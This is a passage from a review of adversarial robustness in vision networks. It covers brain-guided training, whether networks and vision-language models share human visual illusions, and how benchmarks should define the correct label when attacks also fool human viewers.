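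Experiments on monkeys also favor robust networks. Prince, Lo and colleagues (2025) proposed judging networks by how well they can control neurons as well as how well they predict neurons' responses. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* describes such a test on a standard ResNet-50 and a robust version. Both predicted a monkey's responses to natural photographs almost equally well. The next day, the researchers showed the monkey pictures designed using each network to raise or lower a recording site's activity by set amounts, and the robust network's pictures controlled the activity precisely.

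Robust networks may share people's sensitivity to certain small changes and still differ from people in how they judge ordinary pictures. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares, picture by picture, the classification decisions that researchers can read out of two systems' internal activity. Nine robust networks agreed closely with one another but poorly with recordings from monkeys' visual areas. Reznik and colleagues also found that robustness doesn't guarantee that a network sorts pictures into categories as people do.

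### Training networks to respond like a brain

If human vision resists most small changes, engineers might make networks safer by training them to respond as the brain does. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to classify ImageNet photographs and, at the same time, match the activity each photograph would produce in a human brain. No one has scanned people looking at more than a million ImageNet photographs, so the researchers first trained other networks on existing scans to predict that activity.

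They trained seven versions, each guided by a different region of the visual pathway. The regions ranged from V1, where the cortex begins to process simple details, to the temporal-occipital area, which seems to help recognise whole objects. All seven resisted attacks better than a network without guidance. The versions guided by V1 and V2, the next region along, gained the least, and the temporal-occipital version gained the most.

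The study has unusually good controls. Networks guided by random signals, or by real brain responses paired with the wrong pictures, were no more robust than a network without guidance. The improvement therefore seems to come from information about how people see particular pictures, not simply from having a second task. The regions ranked in the same order under five kinds of attack, including AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks run together. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs.

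Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) later tried to find out which features of brain activity help. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep*, they looked at spatial frequency, meaning how coarse or fine the patterns in a picture are. People recognise objects mainly from a middle band of 28 to 56 light-dark cycles across the picture. Among the guided networks and their controls, those that relied more on this band were almost always more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

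Training new networks to rely on the middle band made them less robust. The researchers were testing whether the band makes vision robust, and they scrambled everything outside it in 30% or 50% of the training pictures. The networks did come to rely on the band more, but their robustness fell, and it fell further with the 50% version. Training networks to rely on the coarsest patterns improved robustness slightly, though much less than brain guidance did.

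Shao and colleagues suspect that robustness comes from how the brain represents images, with different views of one object close together and different objects well apart. Even if they are wrong, the result is a reason for engineers to be cautious, because a trait can correlate almost perfectly with robustness in one set of networks and still make a network easier to attack when engineers copy it.

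Across a wider range of networks, resemblance to the brain is a poor guide to robustness. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, attacked 118 networks and compared the results with their scores on 106 tests of brain activity, behaviour and performance. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7% under the weakest attack, and nothing statistically detectable under stronger ones. Some individual tests, particularly those about texture and shape, explained much more of the variation. The researchers kept the attacks weak, with a limit of 1/255 at most, because stronger ones would have defeated the networks completely and hidden the differences between them.

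Hoak and colleagues also had to leave out all seven networks of a well-known brain-inspired type that begins with a simulation of V1. These networks hid or distorted the gradients that AutoAttack needs, so it couldn't run on them properly. An attack that can't find a useful gradient fails even if the network is easy to fool by other means. Earlier reports that these networks were robust may therefore have been too optimistic.

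Researchers have also borrowed from the way human eyesight loses sharpness and colour away from the centre of gaze. In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah and Raj (2023) trained networks on pictures that became blurrier and greyer away from a chosen point. To classify a new picture, the network used five focus points where a person would be likely to look. Its accuracy on attacked or corrupted pictures was 12 to 25 percentage points higher than an ordinary network's. Shah and Raj took precautions against hidden gradients, so these gains are probably real.

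Adversarial training still protected better against attacks, but the blurred training did better against strong corruptions that no attacker had chosen, with an average advantage of up to 7 points. A car maker worried mainly about fog and dirty lenses might reasonably prefer the blurred training, though it would be the wrong choice for someone who expects an attacker with a copy of the network.

### What a perfect copy would inherit

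A network that responded to every picture exactly as a person does would ignore the faint patterns that fool standard networks today, which would be a large improvement. But it would also call a dog a fish after some changes with an L2 size of 30, because people do.

A perfect copy of a person on a computer could be easier to attack than the person, because an attacker with access to the copy could compute its gradients. If a change of size 5 would make a human viewer see a crocodile instead of bananas, it may remain undiscovered while people are the only target, but a white-box attack on the copy might find it in minutes.

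Any change that fooled the copy would then fool people too. Gaziv and colleagues warned in 2023 that their findings could help malicious actors disrupt people's perception without their knowledge or consent. Better models of the brain increase that risk even if no one uses them in a car, although they are also useful for medicine and understanding vision.

Brain-guided training improves on ordinary training, but these are reasons not to treat resemblance to the brain as a safety guarantee. Engineers could combine brain-guided training with adversarial training and test the resulting network under a white-box attack, as they would any other network. The test should also cover human errors, including visual illusions, because a network that learns from human brain responses could learn those too.

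## Should a machine share human visual illusions?

Whether it matters that a network has learned human illusions depends on the network's job. In Adelson's (1995) checker-shadow figure, for example, a cylinder stands on a board of light and dark squares and casts a shadow across part of it. Square A is a dark square in full light, and square B is a light square in the shadow. B looks much lighter than A, but on the page they are the same shade of grey.

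### Two right answers for one figure

The light that a surface sends to the eye depends on both its paint and the lighting:

light sent to the eye = light falling on the surface × share that the paint reflects.

Suppose that light squares reflect 60% of the light and dark squares 20%, and that the shadow cuts the light to a third. If full light counts as 1, then

A sends 1 × 0.20 = 0.20;

B sends 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.20.

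In the checker-shadow figure, squares A and B are the same shade of gray, but A depicts a dark tile in the light and B depicts a light tile in shadow. A light meter should give the same reading for both. But a robot collecting dark tiles should take A and leave B, so it should not treat them as equal. People asked which square is brighter usually pick B. *Adelson's Checker-shadow illusion*, an online version of the figure, calls this sensible because they are judging the material and not the light.

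Adelson's board is also only a drawing, so the right answer depends on whether the question is about the ink or the scene it depicts. On a printed copy, A and B are the same shade, but in the scene B is a lighter square. A tester who asks "which is brighter?" without specifying ink or scene can't fairly mark either answer wrong.

### Why people have illusions

The eye receives only the 0.20, and many combinations of paint and lighting would produce it. On one widely held account, vision settles on the likeliest scene, given the light and what scenes are usually like:

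P(scene | light) is proportional to P(light | scene) × P(scene).

Suppose that 95% of checkerboards that look like Adelson's have a real shadow on them, and the other 5% have darker paint that imitates one. Both kinds send the same light to the eye, so P(light | scene) is the same for both, and a viewer can use only P(scene) to choose between them. A viewer who always assumes a real shadow is right 95% of the time and has an illusion the other 5%.

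The Perceptual Science Group @ MIT lists the clues that people probably use in this figure. B is lighter than the squares around it. Shadows tend to have soft edges, while paint tends to have sharp ones. Where four squares meet, the edges form an X, which usually means a change of paint. The group concludes that the illusion shows the visual system succeeding at its purpose, which is to work out what objects are like, not to measure light. *But Still It Moves* traces a motion illusion to a similar ambiguity. The stripes on a turning barber's pole seem to move upwards because the motion in any small part of the pattern is consistent with more than one direction.

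A rival account explains illusions as side effects of simple processing early in the visual system, with no estimate of the scene. The physicist Ernst Mach proposed a mechanism of this kind, which Adelson, in *Lightness Perception and Lightness Illusions*, describes. In a simplified version, the eye subtracts the average light of a square's neighbours from the light of the square itself. B's neighbours are dark squares in shadow, which send about 0.07, and A's are light squares in full light, which send 0.60:

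B: 0.20 − 0.07 = +0.13;

A: 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40.

The subtraction also predicts that B will look lighter, although it involves no shadows or paint, so this figure alone can't decide between the accounts. In a simpler illusion, two identical grey dots look different on lighter and darker backgrounds. *Study sheds light on a classic visual illusion* (Trafton, 2020) reports that a team led by MIT found experimental evidence that this effect arises in the retina and not in the visual cortex. That counts against the idea that the brain has to interpret the lighting first, but the retina may still have evolved to work this way because the result is usually right.

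The two accounts have different consequences for engineers. If an illusion comes from a way of guessing that is usually right, a machine that does the same job from the same light will probably have it too, and removing it could make the machine worse on ordinary scenes. If the illusion is a by-product of how nerve cells work, engineers can leave it out without making the machine worse.

### Illusions in image networks since 2018

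Networks not trained on illusions provide some evidence. The first demonstrations in modern deep networks came in 2018, though there were earlier tests, such as the one in *The Müller-Lyer illusion as seen by an artificial neural network* (García-Garibay and de Lafuente, 2015).

Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, trained a network to predict the next frame of a video, using about 530,000 images from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps. They then gave it the "rotating snakes", a still picture of coloured rings that seem to turn. The network predicted rotation in the direction people see, and almost none for similar rings that look still to people. The result may not be stable, since a later study of such networks is titled *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural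 networks* (2023).

Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, trained three small networks, each to clean up photographs in a different way. They tested the networks on five greyscale illusions. In the first four, identical grey shapes look different because of their surroundings. In the fifth, uniform grey bands seem to have lighter and darker lines at their borders.

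| Illusion | Removing noise | Correcting colour | Removing blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon | Reproduced | Reversed | Reversed |
| Hong-Shevell | Reproduced | Reproduced | Reproduced |
| White | Reproduced weakly | Reproduced | Reproduced |
| Luminance gradient | Reproduced weakly | Reproduced | Reproduced |
| Chevreul | Missed | Missed | Reproduced |

These results partly support the view that illusions come from doing a useful visual task well. But the task can't be the whole explanation, because small changes to the design of a noise-removing network could remove or reverse an illusion. In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) expect simple brightness and colour illusions in any system that does basic visual tasks in natural surroundings, but they warn that a network's response can differ significantly from a person's.

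Motion networks still mostly fail to reproduce the rotating snakes illusion, in which a still image appears to rotate. *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?* (Rosario, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them, shifting the picture to imitate small eye movements. Nearly all could detect real rotation, but only one, whose design imitates human motion processing, partly reproduced the illusion. Even that network often gave the wrong direction of rotation when the rings were red and green. These results suggest that a system can measure motion well without being susceptible to this illusion.

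### An illusion that monkeys seem to share

After someone watches a waterfall for a while, still objects seem to drift upwards. *Canonical circuit computations for computer vision* attributes this motion aftereffect to brain cells that become less sensitive to the direction they have been responding to. This adaptation also changes where objects seem to be.

*Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (Neuroscience News, October 2026) reported that a team at York University in Canada had found this illusion in people and a matching effect in monkeys' brains, but not in AI vision systems. In the research paper, *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026), 22 people watched stripes drift left or right for 30 seconds, with three-second top-ups later. An object then appeared for a tenth of a second, and the participants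 clicked where its centre had been. On average, they placed it 0.20 degrees of visual angle too far left after rightward motion and 0.13 degrees too far right after leftward motion.

The researchers also recorded from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex and fitted a formula that estimates an object's position from the activity there. They then applied the formula to activity recorded after the monkeys had watched moving stripes. The table gives the difference between the average estimated positions after leftward and rightward motion.

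| Source of the position | Difference |
|---|---|
| People's clicks | 0.33° |
| Monkeys' brain activity | 0.84° |
| SlowFast, a video network | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN, another video network | −0.002° |
| Five image networks | −0.0002° to 0.002° |

An ordinary image network has no memory of earlier pictures, so it cannot show the effect. The researchers therefore made the units in the five image networks tire at rates measured in the monkeys. This weakened the networks' responses but produced no consistent shift in position. A shift did appear when they altered the networks' internal activity to match the full pattern of change they had recorded in the monkeys.

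The monkeys never reported where they saw the object, so the evidence that they share this illusion comes only from recordings of their neurons. The shift in those recordings was statistically clear only after rightward motion. There is other evidence that monkeys have human-like illusions. Subramaniyan, Ecker and colleagues (2013) found in *Macaque Monkeys Perceive the Flash Lag Illusion* that monkeys, like people, see a flash beside a moving object as lagging behind it. Several of the artificial networks are old (AlexNet dates from 2012), and none is a current vision-language model.

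The experiment didn't measure safety, so it doesn't support the claim in Neuroscience News that AI needs this kind of processing to work safely alongside people. For some jobs, AI would probably be safer without it. At 50 metres, an error of 0.20 degrees would misplace a pedestrian by about 17 centimetres, and a self-driving car gains nothing from adding that error to its own. The illusion would be useful in a system that predicts where a driver will think the pedestrian is.

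### Do vision-language models see illusions or remember them?

Vision-language models raise a further problem because they have learned from many web pages that show and explain famous illusions. In the Müller-Lyer figure, for example, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. A model trained on explanations of the figure can answer "they are the same length" without comparing the lines.

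*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested eight models on ten famous illusions and on altered copies that contained no illusion. In the altered Müller-Lyer figure, for example, one line really was much longer. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and a Gemini model recognised illusions, but they also treated most of the altered pictures as illusions. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they did so for all or nearly all of them. They also found illusions in some plain pictures included as an easy check. Ten figures is a small test, but these errors are hard to explain if the models were perceiving as people do. The errors suggest that the models matched each picture to a familiar one and recalled its explanation.

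Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, ran a much larger test with 27 illusions and 15 models. They changed each figure so that the correct answer reversed, and made matching versions without the parts that cause the illusion. A model scored only if it correctly answered two opposite questions, such as "are they the same?" and "are they different?"

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original, misleading parts removed | Altered, misleading parts removed |
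|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |

Even without the misleading parts, GPT-5 got only about half of the altered pictures right. But its accuracy fell almost twice as far between the original and altered pictures when those parts were present (87 points, compared with 44 without them). On size illusions, telling GPT-5 to ignore what it knew and compare carefully raised its accuracy on altered pictures by 64 points but lowered it on the originals by 84. A test that used only the famous originals would have made GPT-5 seem nearly immune to illusions, although it could hardly ever tell when the picture had changed.

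But recall doesn't explain everything. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) used a figure that none of the models checked could name. It shows a short sloping line and a column of 11 dots, and the viewer has to say which dot the line would hit if extended. The right answer is the top dot, but only 6 of 131 people chose it, and the average answer was between the fourth and fifth dots. Five models also answered too low, choosing the top dot in only 2 of 299 trials. In one model that the researchers could examine internally, the part that processes the picture held information about the right dot that was six to eight times more accurate than the model's answers.

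The likeness to people may be partly due to the test's design. Because the correct dot is at the top, every wrong answer is too low, so a model that preferred numbers near the middle would seem to share the human bias. The researchers say that future tests should put the correct dot in the middle.

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) controls better for guessing. The study collected 460,800 answers from two Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, using 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Some drawings reversed the illusion, so a model that always preferred "top" or "left" would match the human error only half the time. Each question came in several forms, including how the picture looks and what is physically there.

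Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked about physical fact. When asked about appearance, it gave illusory answers again, even after the prompt had stated the truth. With extended reasoning on, 85% of its answers that named a side then matched the human illusion, and for the checker shadow 100% did. In 16 of the 25 illusions, Sonnet's answers depended on the parts of the drawing that cause the effect. For four others, including the Kanizsa triangle, both models gave the illusory answer even when those parts were missing or changed, which again suggests recall. Haiku probably relied on recall for the rotating snakes too, since it named the same direction of rotation whichever way the rings should have seemed to turn.

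Sonnet therefore gave both answers that a checker-shadow figure can require. But the test doesn't prove that Sonnet measured anything, because the physical answer to these illusions was always one that a model could recall from an explanation, such as "same". Sonnet judged the drawings with a real 10% difference almost perfectly, but those had no misleading surroundings. Watanabe never combined a real difference with an illusion. GPT-5 failed on that combination, and a test for a measuring system should include it.

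### Which illusions belong in a standard

The same illusion can be right for one job and wrong for another.

| Job | Figure or effect | What the machine should report |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a photograph to a blind person | Checker shadow | A light square in shadow |
| Checking printed ink | Checker shadow | Two equal greys |
| Measuring a technical drawing | Müller-Lyer lines | The true lengths |
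| Locating a pedestrian | Motion aftereffect | The true position |
| Reading stop signs | Rotating snakes | Nothing, since no decision depends on it |

A machine should share an illusion when its users need to know how something looks to people. If a designer asks whether two greys on a poster will seem to match, comparing their pixel values gives the wrong answer. When a machine is measuring something, it should avoid the illusion, and it is often safest not to rely on a general impression of the picture. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, gave a vision-language model tools to draw lines, crop regions and place them side by side. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, altered the pictures to weaken the misleading surroundings and took a majority vote of five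 answers. Their method scored 90.5% on 630 test pictures with Claude Opus 4.6. For measuring a plain grey or a straight line, a short conventional program would be even more reliable.

The stability rule of Hu and colleagues works well for the first kind of job. If a shadow moves over a light square, the light from the square drops from 0.60 to 0.20, but people still judge the paint to be light, so the machine's answer should stay the same too. The rule is wrong for a light meter, because the reading should change. It also fails for the meter in the opposite case. If someone darkens the background around a grey dot, people may say the dot has become lighter, so the rule no longer requires the machine's answer to stay the same, even though the light from the dot hasn't changed.

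### Do shared illusions excuse machine failures?

Human illusions are a weak defense for a manufacturer whose network fails under attack, because attacks on standard networks don't need the special figures that known illusions do. In *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022) ran 1,500 images through video-prediction networks like the one from 2018. The networks' responses clearly separated the motion illusions from other images, although the researchers also found some illusion-like patterns in photographs and art.

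The "special figures" that cause illusions include more than drawings in psychology books. A real waterfall causes an aftereffect, and *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from illusion images found in the real world. People can also create illusions on purpose, as the campaigners in West Vancouver did with their picture of a child. But they needed a large, visible picture in a suitable place, and couldn't have produced the effect by faintly changing whatever drivers were already looking at.

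Illusions and adversarial attacks also produce different errors. An illusion usually changes one property in a predictable direction, as when moving stripes shift an object's apparent position by a fifth of a degree. An attacker can make a standard network give nearly any wrong label they choose. People come closest to this kind of error when they see the much larger image changes that Gaziv and colleagues computed on robust networks. A manufacturer would do better to cite those changes than the Müller-Lyer lines.

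The excuse is reasonable in a narrower case, where the standard is a careful person and the manufacturer can show that careful people make the same error on the same picture while doing the same job. Even then, the comparison must let people use their usual tools. About 95% of the volunteers chose the wrong dot in the Watanabe illusion, so a model that also chooses wrongly is no worse than most people judging by eye. But an engineer who needed to know where the line went would use a ruler, and a machine that replaces the engineer should do as well as the engineer with a ruler.

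## Who decides the right answer when people are fooled too?

An engineer can check where a line goes with a ruler, but no instrument can check what a photograph shows after an attacker has altered it. Bartoldson and colleagues altered a CIFAR-10 test picture of a horse within the customary limit of 8/255, and their network labelled the result a dog. At least two of the three people who looked at the altered picture also called it a dog.

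Whether the network made a mistake depends on what the label should describe. If it should describe the animal that was photographed, the right answer is "horse", and both the network and the people are wrong. If it should describe what people see in the altered picture, the right answer is "dog", and they are all right. Another network that still answered "horse" would be right about the animal but wrong about what the picture looks like to people.

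A standard of human-level robustness must define the right answer as either what people see in the altered picture or the animal that was actually photographed. If the right answer is what people see, they can't be fooled, and no machine can do better than they do. If it is the animal, people can be wrong, so a machine could do better.

### The original label and the viewers' label

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) compares three definitions of a successful attack. Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, f is the network and c is the correct label. The last column assumes that the network recognised the horse in the original picture.

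| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Horse that now looks like a dog, labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | Succeeds |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | Succeeds |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | Fails |

Here c(x) is the original label, "horse", and c(x′) is the viewers' label, "dog". The three definitions agree whenever the network labeled the original correctly and the change doesn't alter what the picture shows. Researchers who study small changes usually assume both conditions.

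Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees the classifier's answer for the altered picture is wrong. Under this definition, a classifier that always gives the correct label can never be fooled, however large the change. If people define the correct labels, then people are perfectly robust by definition.

That holds only for people as a group. If 70% of viewers see a dog and 30% see a horse, "dog" counts as the right answer, and people score 70% on average on that picture. A machine that reliably predicts the majority answer scores 100%. So it can beat a typical individual, but only by being better at guessing what most people will say.

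Researchers seldom use the viewers' label because they would need new human answers for every altered picture. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that those labels usually don't exist. Benchmarks therefore keep the original label, on the assumption that it still fits.

The original label is also a human judgement rather than a direct record of what was photographed. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) explain in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* that the "true" categories in standard datasets come from human consensus or from the people who built the dataset. They collected about 50 new judgements for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Using those judgements, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a few pictures whose official label contradicts what most people see, and concluded that these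 pictures are mislabelled. A CIFAR-10 score under attack therefore compares the network's answer with an earlier human judgement of the clean picture.

Some researchers avoid the conflict by narrowing what counts as an attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) calls a change adversarial only if a reference classifier, which could be a person, gives the original and the changed picture the same label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also excludes any change that alters the true label. Under either definition, the horse that now looks like a dog is not an adversarial example, but a tester still has to find out which pictures have changed class.

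### An estimated human score of 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues ran into this problem while asking why networks do so badly on CIFAR-10 under attack. Their best network classified 93.68% of clean test pictures correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. To find out whether larger networks and more data would close the gap, they trained hundreds of networks and fitted a formula to the results:

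loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

The loss measures the network's error under attack, N is its number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. As N and D grow without limit, the first two terms vanish and only E remains. For artificial training pictures of perfect quality, the fit gave E = 0.48. Their conversion from loss to accuracy then gives

1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 ≈ 0.898,

a plateau of about 90%. "About" matters here, because another of their formulas gave E = 0.52, which the same conversion turns into 86.8%. The plateau is also far away. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

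They then asked whether people would do any better. AutoAttack had beaten the network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions and later the clean ones, marking each answer as high or low in confidence. On average they gave the original label to about 1,675 of the attacked pictures, or 64%. GPT-4, which labelled the same attacked pictures, managed 44%. The researchers assumed that people would get the other 7,371 pictures right, since the network had:

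(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.46%.

The estimate is strikingly close to the predicted plateau, but both figures are uncertain. People probably miss some of the 7,371 pictures as well. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, found that pictures that are easy for people may not be easy for networks. The reverse is probably true of some pictures. Each 1% of the 7,371 that people miss lowers the estimate by about 0.74 points.

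| Share of the 7,371 that people miss | Estimated human score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90.5% |
| 2% | 89.0% |
| 5% | 86.8% |
| 10% | 83.1% |

The attack did not cause all of people's errors on the other 2,629 pictures either. Their accuracy on the attacked pictures was 25% lower than on the clean versions, which means they also missed at least 11% of the clean versions, or roughly 300 pictures. The network also gets about 630 of the 10,000 clean pictures wrong, and all of those count among its 2,629 failures.

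### Removing the invalid pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues argue that a benchmark should leave out invalid adversarial images. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four viewers, including GPT-4, gave it its original label, or if one person did with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of these, including the horse, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

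| | All 10,000 pictures | 9,273 valid pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human score | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Network score divided by human score | 81.5% | 82.4% |

Removing the invalid pictures raises both the network's score and people's by about six points, so the gap between them stays at about 17 points. The average person gave the original label to only about 100 of the 727 invalid pictures, not much better than guessing among ten classes, so most of the pictures removed had counted as errors for both people and the network. Invalid pictures help explain why a perfect score is out of reach, but not why the network scores lower than people.

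Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that networks are closer to human level than researchers had thought. Most of the difference comes from dividing by 90.46% instead of 100%, which turns 73.7% into 81.5%. Dropping the invalid pictures adds less than one point.

Even the 17-point gap may be misleading because, as the researchers note in a footnote, they attacked the network but not the raters. The human scores therefore indicate how well people can still see the right class in pictures designed to fool this network, not how they would do against an attack designed to fool them. Gaziv and colleagues' experiments suggest that a robust network is a fairly good guide to fooling people, but attacking one is still a substitute for attacking the raters themselves. Nobody knows whether an attack aimed at the raters could bring their score down to 80% at 8/255, but if one did, the same network would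 be at 92% of the human score without having improved.

The rule for validity is also lenient. Suppose an altered picture looks equally like a cat and a dog, and each of four viewers picks one at random. At least two will give the original label 11 times out of 16, so the picture usually counts as valid although it shows neither animal clearly. Some invalid pictures may have been unreadable before the attack. The list of 727 also applies to only one network, because an attack on a different network would spoil different pictures, so a tester can't delete those 727 from the benchmark and use the rest to test every network.

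If the original label is the right answer, a network might classify invalid pictures correctly more often than chance, because the pictures may still contain information that people can't see. Bartoldson and colleagues' claim that neither people nor networks can do this is therefore too strong. Li and colleagues' specially trained network, for example, recognised far more of the pictures cut into bent lines than the best person did. A network might also find traces of the horse that people miss, though an attacker with access to that network would then try to remove them.

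However, if an attacker can turn a photograph of a horse and a photograph of a dog into exactly the same picture, any viewer who sees only that picture must be wrong about one of them. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can do this when the two originals differ by no more than 16/255 in any pixel value.

A smaller demonstration suggests that the problem isn't unique to this network. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a lecture in which the audience saw two pictures altered by attacks of size 8/255, with a short list of possible classes. Most of the audience mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the network had. Fort argues that such cases shouldn't automatically count as failures of the network. However, two selected pictures and a short list of classes are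 weak evidence of how common such cases are.

Fort's note also describes what can happen when nobody checks the altered pictures. Other researchers had reported almost completely breaking the same defence, but their program started each of up to 20 rounds from the picture it had already altered, so the changes could add up to 160/255 instead of stopping at the limit of 8/255. Many of the changes were plainly visible. In Fort's preliminary measurement with the limit enforced, the defence still correctly classified more than 20% of the attacked pictures from a 100-class dataset.

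### The best scores in 2026

The 2024 network was still first on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 in April 2026, at 73.71%. The 2017 method of Madry and colleagues scored 44.04% there, and an ordinary network scored 0%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks the 2024 network first.

A modified version of that network ranks second. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowers its score to 73.10%, the figure RobustBench uses to rank it.

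*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reports 76.63% for a defence that includes random steps. The attack in that test averages over 20 random runs to find a useful direction. The 73.71% came from a different procedure, so the higher number doesn't establish a new record on the same test. All of these scores use the original label, and they don't measure how many of the remaining failures people would share.

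### Changes that people notice and networks ignore

In the cases so far, the alteration changed the network's answer and sometimes people's answers too. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, instead altered pictures so that people saw a different class but the network's answer stayed the same. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a robust network still classifies it as a 3.

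They used handwritten digits because networks had become strongly robust only on these images. To alter a digit, their program found the most similar image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it as far as the budget allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. With an L-infinity budget of 0.4, which lets each pixel change by up to 102 of 255 brightness levels, the program succeeded on 37% of images and the researcher on 88%.

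One of the networks they tested had a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy against any change of that size. It gave the original label for 96% of the program's 100 altered pictures. But it agreed with people on only 63% of those pictures and on 12% of the handmade ones, where guessing would give about 10%. The proof behind the guarantee is correct, but it establishes that the network's answer stays the same, and people think the answer should have changed for many of these pictures.

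Adversarial training made this failure more common. When alterations at a budget of 0.3 changed people's answers, an unprotected network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained to resist alterations of 0.3 never did. Agreement fell steadily as networks were trained to resist larger alterations.

The explanation is the budget, the largest change that a robustness requirement covers. For each picture, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people see another class. If the budget is larger than ε*, a network can pass only by keeping a label that people would reject. If it is smaller, the network may still fail on larger changes that don't matter to people. No single budget avoids both problems, because a change that alters what people see can be the same size as one that doesn't. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, an L2 change of 19 replaces the goldfinch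 in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is invisible.

A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a measure always put pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, anyone could classify a new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

Diochnos and colleagues' definitions give the same result in a case simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose an alarm should sound whenever the first of ten switches is on, but a program has learned to sound it only when all ten are on. From a random setting, an attacker has to flip about five switches on average to change the program's answer, so the program looks very stable. But the attacker needs only about half a flip on average to reach a setting where the program is wrong, because it is already wrong in nearly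 half of all settings.

A budget of 102/255 is far larger than the one for CIFAR-10, and digits are mostly pure black and white, so these percentages don't carry over to photographs. But the 727 invalid pictures are evidence that even 8/255 exceeds ε* for some CIFAR-10 photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues looked only at pictures on which the attack succeeded. If the attack changed what people see in any of the other 7,371 while the network kept the original label, the benchmark counted the network as correct. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), it is an open question whether resistance to small changes also affects how a network handles large, obvious ones.

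### Using only the pictures that people agree on

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest with no limit on how much an attacker may change a picture. A network has to tell birds from bicycles, and an attacker with full access to the network may submit any picture, whether altered, rotated or found. The attack succeeds only if every human judge is certain that the picture shows one class and the network gives the other. The network may abstain, so it loses only by making a confident mistake. It must also correctly classify at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures, which prevents it from abstaining every time.

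This rule uses the viewers' label but excludes pictures they disagree on. If every judge sees a dog in the altered horse picture, "dog" is correct. Other studies use different cutoffs for agreement, and the choice can determine the result. If eight of ten people say "dog" and two confidently say "horse", this rule excludes the picture, while a majority rule would make "dog" correct.

| Rule | Status of the picture |
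|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues: 70% agree on a new label | Now a dog |
| Bartoldson and colleagues: one confident person is enough | Still a valid horse |
| Brown and colleagues: every judge must be certain | Not usable |

When the judges must be unanimous, the result also depends on how many there are. If 95% of people would call a picture a bird, three judges will all call it a bird 86% of the time, but 20 judges will do so only 36% of the time. Brown and colleagues ask for at least three judges.

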